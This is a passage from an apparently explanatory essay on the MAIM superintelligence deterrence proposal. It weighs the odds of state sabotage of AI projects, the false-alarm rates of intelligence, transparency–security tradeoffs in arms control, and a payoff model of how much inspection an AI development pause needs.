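3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

The chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's judgments, but they show that the proposal could make things much worse.

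Whether a government should protect AI laboratories more tightly depends on which outcome it fears most. According to Delaney, someone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity and put data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Someone who prefers the race should harden the data centers and threaten severe retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security strong enough to keep out a superpower is implausible, and that trying to achieve it raises the risk of escalation. But weak security makes it easier for a rival to steal the model.

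### Seeing the danger in time

A state must be able to recognize a dangerous AI project before it can sabotage it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published on AI Frontiers, a site that Hendrycks edits, argues that neither the United States nor China could do this reliably. Chips and data centers are easiest to watch, but a new algorithm may matter more, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested. The work is also spread across many laboratories. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and the spying itself could start a crisis or help the spying state catch up.

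A threat of sabotage also gives each side a reason to make its AI look weaker than it is. Each side will then trust the other's disclosures less, and may attack early because it expects the other to do so.

False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that 10% of the projects a state watches are dangerous, and that its spies recognize 80% of those but mistake 5% of the harmless ones for dangerous. Out of 100 projects, they would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag 4.5, so more than a third of the alarms would be false. If only 5% of the projects were dangerous, more than half of the alarms would be false.

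Evidence can also arrive late. About seven months passed between the officials' public allegation about DeepSeek's Blackwell chips and DePue's technical evidence. A saboteur would have needed to know before training ended. Governments may well have known earlier than they said, but an allegation about a type of chip is far from proof that a project is dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would destabilize any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They argue that frightened states would consider sabotage anyway, so it is better for states to agree on warnings and limits first. They also think that most projections leave months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would be enough time to respond.

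Uncertainty about rivals' hidden capabilities isn't unique to MAIM, but the harm from a mistake depends on what a government has prepared to do. The alarms before the first Soviet atomic test led to a little laboratory work, while an alarm under MAIM could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. The proposal makes most sense to someone who thinks such attacks are coming regardless, but for anyone who doubts that, it adds a danger.

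A second dispute is about how clear the threat must be. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has an obvious red line, a nuclear attack, while AI development has none. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that vague threats can also work. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down its power grid. But a rival knows when it is attacking a power grid, whereas a laboratory that automates its research a little more each month may not know that it has crossed a red line.

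### Why a state might hide weakness

Rivals usually don't solve the problem of poor visibility by letting each other look. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to a "transparency–security tradeoff". Inspectors have to see enough to make cheating likely to fail, but what they see may also help their own side win a war, for example by revealing where a base is poorly defended. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection reveals enough to catch cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned.

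In their account, no level of inspection in Iraq after 1991 satisfied both sides. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even when it had no weapons to hide, because it feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have exposed how weak those forces were. But the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary spying.

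Secrecy is weak evidence of strength. Suppose 80% of states with a secret AI program would turn inspectors away, as would 60% of states without one. If the chance of a program was 10% before a refusal, it is only about 13% afterward. A state may instead be hiding that its chips are poor, that its best model is months behind, or that one attack could shut down its largest data center. During the missile gap scare, Soviet secrecy concealed a force of only four launchers.

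In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret military capability if they could duplicate it and the rival might struggle to counter it. By that reasoning, a state should be reluctant to demonstrate a particular method of breaking into computers, since the rival could then repair the flaw it exploits. The state has less to lose by publishing a model's general test scores. Voluntary disclosures are therefore least likely to include the capabilities most useful in a surprise attack.

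The tradeoff should be milder at some AI sites than at others. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where private firms own the sites, the press is free and few military secrets are nearby. This describes American laboratories better than Chinese ones, although both countries would worry about commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping large training clusters apart from computers that run military AI, so that inspecting one reveals nothing about the other. AI Prospects proposes systems that would confirm compliance without revealing how a model works, but predicts they will come only after AI has made software far more secure.

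### How much inspection is enough

Inspection doesn't have to catch every violation, because a government that expects to be caught fairly often may decide not to cheat. In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 if both sides keep to a pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and the race resumes. If *d* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is unattractive when

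3.2(1 − *d*) + 1.0*d* ≤ 2.5,

so *d* must be at least 32%. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, which is little comfort to a planner who doubts that the rival calculates this way.

The result also depends on how much a secret advance is worth. If its payoff were 10 instead of 3.2, inspectors would need an 83% chance of catching it. A planner who thinks winning brings permanent dominance will therefore reject inspections that look adequate to someone who expects a modest advantage. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the model includes the resources monitoring uses but not the secrets it might expose.

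In the main example, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until about 19 months into a planned three-year pause. By then, new chips let a country advance in secret so quickly that detecting it in time costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last almost 32 months. If it costs twice as much, the countries never agree.

Hidden chips would bring that date forward. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, even if its models were still six months behind, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither country would pay for that much monitoring at Gan's original price, but both would at half that price. Inspectors who underestimate how many chips a rival has will visit too rarely. Planning visits around the largest stock that the evidence allows is a worst-case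 assumption with only modest drawbacks, as long as the extra visits don't expose military secrets. Research on cheaper monitoring would help whichever estimate is right, and Delaney recommends it both to people who favor sabotage threats and to people who favor racing.
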